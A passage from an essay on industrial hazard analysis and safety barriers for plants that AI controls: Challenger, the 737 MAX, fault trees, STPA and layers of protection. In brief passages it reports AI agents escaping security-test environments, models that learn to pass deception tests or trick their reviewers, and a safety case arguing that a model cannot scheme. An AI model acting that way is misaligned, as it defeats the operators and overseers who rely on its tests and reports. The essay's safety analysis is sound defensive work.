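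More erosion followed, some of it worse than before, and each time the engineers revised their view of what was acceptable. In 1985 gas burned through a primary ring and damaged the backup. NASA then placed a formal restriction on launches and waived it for every later flight. On 27 January 1986 the forecast for the next morning was below freezing, and engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching. NASA officials objected to the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

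In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process that led to the decision to launch the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation comes to accept a breach of its safety norms because nothing bad has yet followed. Most of the people involved followed the rules and thought the launch was safe, so stricter punishment for breaking rules would have achieved little.

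Challenger's last flight was the 25th of the shuttle programme, and the 24 successes before it were weaker evidence than they seemed. If one flight in 25 were fatal, the chance of 24 successes in a row would be

0.96^24 ≈ 0.38

or better than one in three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA managers put the risk at one in 100,000. NASA went on to fly the shuttle 135 times in all, and lost two.

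A promised schedule can create enough pressure by itself, even without a competitor. NASA had no commercial rival when it got into this position, and the race to the Moon was long over. Chernobyl also belonged to a state with no competitor to beat.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing was competing with Airbus, which had announced a more efficient version of its A320. Boeing decided to put larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, because this was quicker and cheaper than building a new aircraft. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail.

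In the original design, MCAS worked only in rare, steep manoeuvres at high speed. Two different kinds of measurement had to agree before it acted, and it could move the tail surface by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing decided it also needed MCAS at low speed. It raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped one of the two measurements. A single faulty sensor could now trigger MCAS, even though the aircraft carried two sensors of that type. MCAS could also act again after the pilots had corrected it.

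Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a fault and respond within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The company had a financial reason to play down the differences between the new model and the old one, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the new model required simulator training.

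Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf did much of the safety work. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that key FAA certification engineers did not know how much stronger MCAS had become. The first crash, off Indonesia in October 2018, killed 189 people. The FAA then estimated that without a software fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. A second aircraft crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. The combined death toll of 346 is about a third of the threshold for an accident comparable with Chernobyl or Bhopal.

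A chemical plant could make the same mistake with AI without any single reckless decision. It might start with a model that only gives advice, then let the model move one valve within narrow limits, and later widen the limits because the results have been good. A hazard review done when the model only gave advice would not be enough once it controlled equipment, just as Boeing's analysis of the weaker version of MCAS was not enough for the stronger one.

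### Are AI companies drifting in the same way?

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that four mechanisms led to Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX crashes, and that all four now operate in AI companies. Production pressure shifts the burden of proof to people who urge caution, who must show that something is unsafe. Success creates false assurance, because people take the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. Structural secrecy, which results simply from dividing work among many teams, keeps warnings from reaching the people who could act on them. Independent oversight erodes as regulators come to trust the companies they supervise.

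The evidence is clearest for structural secrecy. OpenAI's leaders handling the compromise on 5 July did not grasp the significance of what another team had seen in late May, which can happen without anyone hiding anything. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Google kept its own May incidents quiet for months. By the time Google confirmed them, it was one of the few AI labs that had not disclosed a lapse, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). This silence differs from structural secrecy because it kept information from the public and from other companies using the same tester, and it is little evidence of how warnings travel inside Google.

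False assurance is harder to establish. Anthropic had been running cybersecurity tests since February 2025, and it admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had also overlooked the tests during a company-wide security drive in the spring. Normalization of deviance means that people see a breach and get used to it, but nobody at Anthropic knew that the test environment was connected to the internet. OpenAI's case fits better, because its staff saw the activity on 27 June and let the run continue. Anthropic's training environments may also fit, because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about them as false alarms.

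Meta's launch of its personal agent, Muse, is an example of production pressure. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company fixed a serious flaw that could have let a user reach sensitive internal databases. Six weeks later, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described employees' concerns that Muse might be mixing up different users' conversations and exposing private data.

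The companies have also slowed down, at considerable cost. OpenAI paused part of its training, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. An OpenAI engineer quoted in Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) described the company as "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave it reasons both to hurry and to avoid another scandal. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April, before it knew of any break-in, which is better evidence of caution than a pause after an accident. NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months after Challenger but still lost Columbia in 2003, after years of accepting that insulating foam broke off and struck the shuttle during launch.

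The claim about eroding oversight is the weakest of the four. Outside oversight of AI has always been slight, so there was little to erode, and it was growing in the autumn of 2026. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but that it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. According to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026), METR's researchers have since gained the same access to internal systems as employees. But METR sees only what Anthropic agrees to show it and cannot stop a release, whereas the FAA could ground an aircraft, despite its failures with Boeing.

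Barkett and colleagues caution that "consistency is not proof", because departures of safety staff and revised safety policies could also mean that companies are learning. They acknowledge that AI companies are more aware of the danger than NASA or Boeing were, and that faults in AI are harder to identify than a burnt O-ring. Their cases also show how drift leads to disaster but not how often it does, which would require studying organisations that faced the same pressure and had no disaster.

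They propose to tell learning from drift by looking at what leads a company to change its safety rules. A company that is learning should change them when it gets new safety information, while a drifting company should loosen them when a competitor moves ahead. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff have 30 minutes to establish that one of the most severe alerts is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. This looks like learning, but almost any company would tighten its rules so soon after an accident. The rules will be harder to keep when a competitor is about to release a better model and there has been no incident for a year.

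### Faster licensing for reactors that power AI

AI companies need so much electricity that they have added to the pressure to build nuclear reactors quickly. In May 2025 President Trump signed several orders to speed up reactor licensing, one of which covers power for AI data centres. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, must now decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and reconsider its radiation limits. Some test reactors can get approval from the Department of Energy instead of an NRC licence. The orders set a target of three such reactors running by 4 July 2026.

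Supporters argue that the old process was needlessly slow. Only two of the reactors that the NRC had approved since 1978 had entered commercial operation when Trump signed the orders. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent about $500 million preparing one application. Delay can also cause deaths if fossil fuels supply the power instead. Our World in Data, a research publication, estimates about 2.8 deaths per terawatt-hour for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power, including those from Chernobyl. The NRC's staff have shown that they can work faster by finishing the safety review of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months instead of the planned 27.

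Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf disagree in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They argue that governments are using the race for AI to justify weaker nuclear safety rules. They also object to plans to draft licensing documents with language models, because engineers find faults in a design partly by working through the safety argument. Critics of the orders also worry about the NRC's independence because Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025.

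A deadline does little harm if reviewers can still refuse a licence when it arrives, but it is dangerous if unanswered safety questions count in the applicant's favour. This happened when Thiokol's engineers could not prove that launching Challenger was unsafe. Chernobyl's Unit 4 also went into service with a question about its backup power unanswered.

The Department of Energy's route is more worrying because the department is promoting the same reactors it has to judge. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because one agency had been doing both jobs. The new test reactors are mostly small and contain much less radioactive material than Chernobyl did, so an accident would probably do far less damage.

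## Finding the hazards before an accident

Even a long licence review can cover only the accidents that somebody has thought of. When asked what could go wrong, people tend to name the last accident they heard about. Safety engineers therefore ask narrower questions about every pipe, part or command in turn.

### Guide words and failure modes

Engineers at ICI, a British chemical company, developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1960s. A team of engineers and operators goes through the plant's diagrams one section at a time. It notes what each section is meant to do, picks a quantity such as flow or temperature, and describes possible deviations by combining that quantity with guide words: no, more, less, reverse, as well as, part of, other than. "No flow", for example, means a blocked or empty pipe. According to a University of Idaho textbook, the team then looks for the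 causes and consequences of each deviation, decides whether the existing protection is adequate, and suggests a change if it is not. The international standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), also covers preparation, records and follow-up.

In the chemical factory with two chillers, the team would at some point combine "less" with "cooling". One obvious cause of less cooling is that a chiller is off. The team would work through the consequences, find that the alarm and the shutdown then come too late, and ask for a rule that keeps the second chiller on.

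Guide words can also reveal the danger at Bhopal. Applying "as well as" to the contents of the tank gives water as well as methyl isocyanate, and the West Virginia survey had warned about the reaction between the two.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the American military set out as a procedure in 1949, an engineer lists each part of a system, the ways it can fail and what would follow. A common version scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores. In the waterworks, the chlorine sensor in the outgoing pipe might stop working, which sets off an alarm at once. It might also drift low, so that the software adds more chlorine while the screen shows a normal reading. If both failures score 8 for severity and 3 for frequency, but the dead sensor scores 1 for difficulty of detection and the drifting sensor scores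 9, their final scores are 24 and 216.

Reliability engineers call the drifting sensor a hidden failure. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (December 2025), by a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer, compares such failures to a flat spare tyre, which drivers may not notice until they need it. The engineer fears that AI training can turn evident failures into hidden ones. If developers train a model until it passes their tests for deception, it may have become honest or just better at passing tests.

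FMEA suits a sensor, which can fail in perhaps five ways. For a trained model, the table might have a single row that reads "wrong output, cause unknown". *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) offers a fuller example, in which training rewards a model for tricking its human reviewers and the model later takes harmful actions of its own. The example is plausible, but it does not divide the model into parts whose failures anyone has counted.

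### Fault trees and their arithmetic

A fault tree works backwards from an accident. The engineer writes the accident at the top and its causes underneath. An AND gate means all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means any one is enough.

Suppose the top event is badly over-chlorinated water reaching the town. This takes three failures: the dosing software orders an overdose, the automatic shut-off does not stop the pump, and the operator does not notice. The software orders an overdose once in two years, or 0.5 times a year, and the operator misses one in ten. The shut-off fails if its sensor reads low or its switch sticks, and each has a 1% chance of being faulty at any moment. An OR gate roughly adds small probabilities, so the shut-off fails about 2% of the time. The AND gate multiplies:

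0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.001

The town would receive over-chlorinated water about once in a thousand years.

Multiplying is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that one does not make another more likely. Now suppose the works has a single chlorine sensor, which supplies the software, the shut-off and the operator's screen. When it drifts low, the software raises the dose, the shut-off does not trip and the screen looks normal. A sensor that drifts once in 50 years, and stays wrong for six months on average until its yearly calibration, is faulty 1% of the time, just as the tree assumed. But each drift is now enough to cause the accident without any other failure, so the frequency is at least

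1 ÷ 50 = 0.02 a year

or once in 50 years. That is 20 times the first answer, although every part is as reliable as before.

Engineers look for such weaknesses by listing the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that produce the top event. Every cut set in the original tree contains three failures, but with the shared sensor, one contains only the sensor's failure. If the shut-off and the screen had a second sensor of a different make, the frequency would return to about once in a thousand years.

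An event tree runs in the other direction. It starts with one fault and branches at each barrier, depending on whether it works, until every branch ends in an outcome. In probabilistic risk assessment, analysts use fault trees to find the probability at each branch of the event tree, then estimate the harm from each outcome.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975. The study put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Reviewers appointed by the NRC concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary. Yet a risk assessment can rank dangers usefully even if its overall probabilities are unreliable. The study had ranked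 small leaks and operator errors above the huge pipe break that designers feared most, and the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 was a small leak that operators made worse.

Oil companies often estimate risks only roughly. According to the MIRI essay, they sort risks into a grid by severity and likelihood, with each likelihood level ten times the one below it. The highest yearly risk they routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a one in 10,000 chance of one death. They demand far more protection against an accident that could poison a nearby city, and they do not start an operation unless they can show it is safe enough.

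### Unsafe commands

The methods above mostly look for parts that fail, but Nancy Leveson argued that a system of reliable parts can still be dangerous. Her alternative, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), treats an accident as a failure of control. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use it on real projects.

The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing the controllers, which may be people, teams or programs, the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. Next they ask how each command could be unsafe. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists four possibilities: the command is missing, giving it causes a hazard, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or not long enough. Finally, they ask what could cause each unsafe command.

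The table applies this to an AI that doses chlorine into the town's water.

| Unsafe command | Harm | How it could happen | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose given when not needed | Chlorine collects in a still pipe and reaches the first customers all at once | The main pump stops, but the AI goes on using the last flow reading | The dosing pump has power only while a separate switch detects moving water |
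| Dose missing | Germs reach the town | The AI is saving chlorine and cuts the dose to nothing when readings look high | The equipment adds a fixed minimum dose per litre, which the AI cannot change |
| Dose too late | Muddy water leaves the works with too little chlorine | The AI reacts only to the sensor in the outgoing pipe | A sensor at the intake raises the dose before the muddy water arrives |
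| Extra dose stopped too soon | The last of the muddy water leaves with too little chlorine | The AI lowers the dose as soon as the outgoing reading recovers | The extra dose continues until the intake has been clear for longer than water takes to cross the works |

An FMEA would probably miss the cases in the last two rows, because every part works as designed. The requirements must also be consistent with each other. The minimum dose is set per litre because a minimum per hour would conflict with the rule against dosing still water. A full analysis would need more rows, most importantly one for a dose that is necessary but far too large.

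Drawing the feedback paths can also expose a hidden dependence, such as the pool alarm in Brühl that needed an outside email service. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months analysing the reliability of a service. They found defects, and Google says that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is Google's own judgement in hindsight, but the trial took little work.

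### Applying the methods to advanced AI

Mylius found that the leading AI companies' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but described no systematic search for hazards. He applied STPA to the safeguards around an AI agent doing research inside an AI company. One of the causes he identified was that security staff might detect a problem but lack the authority to stop the work.

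In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) reconstructed a typical developer's safeguards from public documents. They used STPA and two related methods, one for finding gaps in an early design and one for tracing how ordinary variations in people's work add up. The documents named someone who could expand a model's use before an audit, but no one who could restrict it. They also mentioned a power to pause a model, but not who held it.

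The STPA analysis showed that an order to stop an agent can arrive too late because alerts wait in a queue or the company takes too long to decide. The study of ordinary variation described a slower danger, in which a company under pressure to be productive may grant more exceptions, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and let the number of changes outgrow the number of reviewers. Safeguards that should back one another up then weaken together, which makes company policy a common cause of failure.

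Carlucci and colleagues could not confirm that any of this happens inside a real company, and companies may do more than they publish. But OpenAI's slow response to the security alert about its escaping agents was soon a real example of the late stop.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to put numbers on the risk. Assessors review a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths from these to possible harms, and work backwards from the harms. They then place each path in a broad band of likelihood and severity, and a workbook combines the bands into a report card. The method forces assessors to write down their assumptions, though the bands still depend on their judgement.

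*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) aims for finer estimates by multiplying how often a chain of events starts, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm results. Experts give a best guess and a range for each quantity. A computer then draws thousands of random combinations from those ranges, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, to show how widely the estimate could vary.

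Researchers developed the method on cyberattacks. In the companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a panel of security experts made the estimates for one scenario, and the researchers experimented with using language models to make estimates for more scenarios. Jackson and colleagues report that the study found that AI increased the risk across types of attack. The language models' estimates are weak evidence for this, since the models may make the same mistakes. To use the method for industrial accidents, analysts would have to replace the number of attackers with the number of plants and the hours the software runs.

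Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts on what such models still lack. Most of the models treat their quantities as independent, which is rarely justified. A model with ten quantities has 45 pairs that might be related. As with the shared sensor, the steps of an attack are linked, because an AI system that gets better at one step has probably got better at the next.

The MIRI essay applies the oil industry's risk grid to human extinction. It takes a probability of 5–10% from a survey of AI researchers and concludes that a mature industry would stop work at once. It also notes that no major AI company has published an estimate of its residual risk, the risk that remains after precautions. It is reasonable to ask for that figure. But the alarming position on the grid is based entirely on the survey, not on a hazard analysis, and the essay acknowledges that it compares the total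 risk from a whole field with yearly risks from single projects. It does not estimate the risk of an accident like Bhopal.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry introduced the formal version in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). For the chlorine AI, the top claim might be that the system will not make the town's water unsafe. Each hazard in the STPA table would have its own supporting claim, with test results, calculations and maintenance records as evidence.

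Google DeepMind has published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argues that a misaligned AI would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an understanding of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that tests showed the model did not have both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes about four person-months spent looking for weaknesses in that argument.

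The reviewers found two cases of great damage without any stealth. One was CrowdStrike's faulty update. The other was a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, which sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Both involved access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks. The CrowdStrike example is convincing, but Knight Capital's loss is less than half the $1 billion that the reviewers use as a threshold for severe harm.

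The reviewers judged that the tests gave only weak support for the claim that Gemini lacked these abilities in real use. They could not tell whether Google relied on the safety case when it released the model or wrote it only as research, so its gaps do not prove that the release was careless. The safety case also seems to cover only misalignment. The reviewers warn that unreliability could cause severe harm too, and that is the more likely route to an industrial accident.

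Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think most safety cases for advanced AI start too late. Developers finish a model, test it and argue that it is safe because the tests revealed nothing bad. An aircraft maker also has to show that it made careful choices throughout the design, and the safety case stays in use until the aircraft is retired. They warn that without that work, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision already taken.

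### When nobody can list the failures

Fault trees and probabilistic assessments need a list of possible failures and a probability for each. Critics object that nobody can supply either for a learned model. Engineers can estimate the reliability of a power grid from the failure rates of its transformers and breakers, but a neural network has no such parts. Wisakanto and colleagues concede this, and compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that safety-critical industries expect a system to fail rarely and in predictable ways. Carlucci and colleagues decided against using probabilities because there has never been a catastrophic loss of control from which to estimate a rate.

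Wisakanto and colleagues reply that broad bands reflect the uncertainty. Bands do prevent false precision, but choosing one is still a guess if nobody knows whether a model fails once in a hundred times or once in a hundred thousand.

A better reply is to analyse the commands instead of the model. The chlorine AI controls one pump, and the requirements in the table hold whatever the reason for a bad command. Engineers can also assume that the AI is terrible. If it ordered an overdose every week instead of every two years, the original fault tree would give

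52 × 0.02 × 0.1 ≈ 0.1 a year

or an accident every ten years. The works would then need one more independent barrier, failing no more than once in a hundred times, to get back to one accident in a thousand years. Nobody has to know the AI's true failure rate, provided it is no worse than the assumption and the AI cannot interfere with the barriers.

This works poorly for an agent that can write programs and sign in to other systems, because nobody can list everything it might do. Its owners would have to limit its access until the list was short, which would make the agent less useful.

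Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. They want research into AI that developers can prove is safe, because today's models are too opaque for such guarantees. A waterworks can already get a firm guarantee from a switch that cuts power to the dosing pump, provided the switch works, and engineers can measure how often it fails.

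In *Unsafe at any AUC* (July 2026), Kroll, Smart and colleagues doubt that AI is so different. Complex software surprised its makers long before machine learning. They describe six lessons from past disasters that the AI industry has not learned: organisations misjudge risks, reward growth over safety, are always in a rush, discourage bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe system, and push responsibility onto operators and users. They also warn that multiplying small probabilities that a manufacturer has merely asserted creates a false sense of control.

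Their claim that the investigation found no departure from procedure by the Chernobyl operators goes too far. The IAEA's advisers still held in 1992 that the crew had kept the reactor running when the rules required a shutdown. The evidence better supports their broader point that in many disasters, as at Bhopal, somebody already knew about the hazard, and a better search would not have helped unless someone acted on the result. They add that appointing an official critic achieves little if the critic has no protection and no influence over the decision.

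### Near misses and incident databases

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

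In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for American aviation. NASA removes names from the reports and circulates the lessons. People who report an unintentional breach within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. NASA was a good choice to run the system because it has no power to punish pilots.

AI has no equivalent on that scale. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, had collected more than 1,000 incidents by 2025, mostly from news reports. The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies incidents by cause and type of harm. The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop considered such records useful but biased, partly because developers publicise successes more readily than failures. The records often lack detail about which AI system or ability was involved and how much of the harm came from AI rather than people. Estimates of the damage also vary widely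 between sources, which makes it hard to check a risk model against past events.

For industrial accidents, the biggest gap is near misses, because journalists rarely hear of them. When the tank with two chillers reached 73°C and cooled again, the software recorded a success. Calculating a rate from a count of incidents also requires knowing how often people used the system. Anthropic could calculate a rate from its search of its security tests because it had a log of every run, but few outsiders have such records.

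Plants could record each time an operator took over from an AI or a fixed limit blocked its command, along with hours of operation. If 500 waterworks matched the original fault tree, they would see about 250 overdose orders a year. The shut-offs would miss five of these a year, and the operators would then miss one every two years. From a year of shared records, the plants could tell whether the shut-offs were missing five or fifty, probably before anyone was hurt. If each works relied on a single sensor, however, sensor drift would defeat all three barriers at once, causing about ten further accidents a year with no near miss beforehand.

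## Engineering barriers between an AI error and a disaster

A barrier that relies on a sensor can fail when the sensor does, so engineers prefer protection that does not have to detect anything. Under IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, designers should first make the process itself safe, then add guards and protective devices, and use warnings and instructions only for the danger that remains. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces a technical report by the standards bodies ISO and IEC, keeps this order for equipment under AI control.

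### Keeping less of the hazard

Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at ICI, summed up the principle in the title of a 1978 article, "What you don't have, can't leak." The Bhopal plant kept at least two weeks' supply of methyl isocyanate. DuPont later made the same chemical in Texas and used it immediately, so it had only a little on hand at any time.

Union Carbide's sister plant in West Virginia kept storing methyl isocyanate (MIC) under later owners. In 2008, when Bayer owned it, a runaway reaction killed two workers and threw a steel vessel weighing more than two tonnes across a unit that also held a tank of MIC. Bayer then cut its stock by 80% and gave up the chemical in 2011.

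Waterworks can replace liquid chlorine with bleach, which doesn't send a poisonous cloud over the town if it spills. Washington's main sewage works switched within weeks of the September 11 attacks.

Keeping only a small stock of hazardous material limits the harm from any AI error, including errors that nobody foresaw in a hazard review. The drawback is tighter coupling between stages of the process. A plant without a buffer has to stop within minutes if one stage fails, which leaves the operators or the AI less time to respond correctly.

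### Limits that software cannot change

A pump's capacity limits the dose it can deliver. If a waterworks normally adds one milligram of chlorine per litre and its pump can add at most four, no command can raise the concentration above the World Health Organization's guideline of five. This limit holds only at full flow. When the town uses half as much water, the same pump could add eight milligrams per litre, so the works also needs a device that adjusts the pump's speed to the flow.

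The Therac-25, a Canadian radiotherapy machine, shows what can happen when software replaces hardware safeguards. Its predecessor had circuits and mechanical locks that blocked a dangerous beam whatever the software did. The makers left most of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died. A physicist later found one of the same software faults in the older machine, where it had blown fuses but harmed no patients.

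An AI supplier might likewise argue that a good controller makes the old locks unnecessary. A long record without accidents would be poor evidence for this if the locks had been correcting the controller's mistakes.

### A separate shutdown system

Some hazards have no simple physical limit, so plants add a separate shutdown system called a safety instrumented system. IEC 61508 grades these systems by safety integrity level (SIL). For a system that has to act no more than once a year, the level depends on how likely it is to fail when needed. For one that works continuously, such as a control that holds a speed below a limit, the level depends on the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

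| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour, if it works continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

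Chemical plants almost never use SIL 4. Engineers who find that they need it usually change the process instead.

How often staff test the system matters as much as how well someone built it. A shutdown system sits idle, so a fault can stay hidden until the next test, on average for half the interval between tests. If λ is the number of hidden faults per year and T is the interval in years, the chance of failure when needed is roughly

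λ × T ÷ 2

A system that develops a hidden fault once in 50 years and is tested once a year is out of action 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01 of the time, so it fails one time in a hundred when needed. Monthly tests reduce this to less than one in a thousand.

Testing can introduce faults too. In 2005, at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London, a tank's gauge stuck while petrol was flowing in. A separate switch should have stopped the flow when the tank was full, but it did not work because nobody had refitted a padlock that held its test lever in position. More than 250,000 litres of petrol overflowed and the vapour exploded, injuring 43 people.

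### A simple controller that takes over

A shutdown is expensive, and stopping a plant abruptly can be dangerous. In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha developed a gentler alternative called Simplex. A complex controller runs the equipment while the equipment stays inside a safe region. When a monitor detects that the equipment is nearing the edge of that region, a simple controller takes over. The simple controller may be inefficient, but engineers can prove what it will do.

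The boundary has to leave the simple backup controller enough time to act. In the chemical factory with two chillers, warm feed raised the tank to 75°C while only one chiller was running. Two chillers can control the reaction up to about 83°C. On the same assumptions as before, the tank would go from 75°C to 83°C in about 12 minutes, but the second chiller needs 20 minutes. Even a perfect backup controller that took over at 75°C would therefore lose control of the reaction, unless it had another way to stop it.

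The monitor would have to track spare cooling capacity instead of temperature, and start the second chiller whenever the one already running could not cope with a tank at, say, 78°C. Such rules can remove the reason for using AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that simple limits may be so tight that the AI merely copies the limiter. It suggests using the physics of the equipment to calculate a range of operating conditions that the equipment will not leave even under the worst allowed command. This works for a tank, whose physics engineers know well, but is much harder for a national grid.

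### Alarms, manual control and containment

An alarm helps only if someone has time to understand it. Before a 1994 explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds.

AI could pick out the alarms that matter, but it could also add false ones. Suppose a model checks a pump every hour, detects 99% of real faults and gives a false alarm in one check out of a thousand. It will give about nine false alarms a year. If a real fault occurs once in ten years, operators will see nearly 90 false alarms for every real one, and will probably have stopped paying attention by the time the real one comes. CISA and its partner agencies advise owners to compare false alarms with real faults in this way before they rely on a system.

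The agencies also want plants to decide in advance how bad the AI's output must be before control returns to ordinary automation or to people. Contracts should let operators switch off AI features, and emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. These measures help little if the staff have forgotten how to run the plant. A person who takes over may also make things worse. In an example from the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a driver who cannot see ice on the road takes control of a self-driving car because it seems to be going too slowly.

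The remaining barriers limit the harm after a release has begun. Three Mile Island had a containment building that held, whereas Chernobyl had nothing comparable over its reactor. Tanks of liquid usually stand inside walls meant to contain spills, though at Buncefield the walls leaked. Scrubbers, water curtains, sirens and distance from houses can reduce the harm whatever caused the leak, even if nobody anticipated the cause. These barriers rank last because they must deal with a cloud or fire that already exists, often within minutes.

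### A layers-of-protection calculation

Engineers use layers-of-protection analysis to check whether a plant has enough barriers. They multiply how often something goes wrong by the chance that each barrier fails. A barrier counts only if it can stop the particular accident being analyzed on its own, does not depend on the initial fault or the other barriers, and can be tested.

Suppose an AI cools a reactor like the one in the chemical factory, but with every barrier designed properly. The AI chooses an unsafe setting once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. The alarm and the operator together fail to correct it one time in ten. The shutdown system fails one time in a hundred, and so does the relief system, meaning the relief valve and a scrubber big enough for the gas. The frequency of a toxic release is then

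0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 a year

or one in a million. If the AI also runs the alarms, whatever led it to choose the unsafe setting may also keep it from sounding an alarm. In the worst case the operator never hears of the problem, so that barrier drops out of the multiplication. The shutdown system drops out too if the AI can change its limits.

| What the AI controls | Calculation | Releases per plant | Expected releases among 1,000 plants |
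|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 1 in 1,000,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 years |
| Cooling and alarms | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 100 years |
| Cooling, alarms and shutdown | 0.1 × 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 a year |

The AI is equally good in every row, and the thousandfold difference comes entirely from what it can reach.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers the risk of an accident that could kill 50 or more people intolerable if it exceeds one in 5,000 a year. If a release at this plant could kill that many, the arrangement in the last row would be unacceptable even at a single plant. Other fields accept more risk. The MIRI essay gives NASA's limit as a one in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that governments have never agreed on such thresholds for AI, and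 that AI companies and safety organisations have filled the gap with their own tolerances. The calculation avoids part of this dispute because a chemical plant can use its existing limit, whatever makes the cooling fail.

Several assumptions lie behind the table:

- The barriers fail independently. All three fail together only once in 100,000 unsafe settings. If some hidden link disabled them all just once in a thousand, the true frequency would be about one in 10,000 a year, a hundred times higher than the first row.
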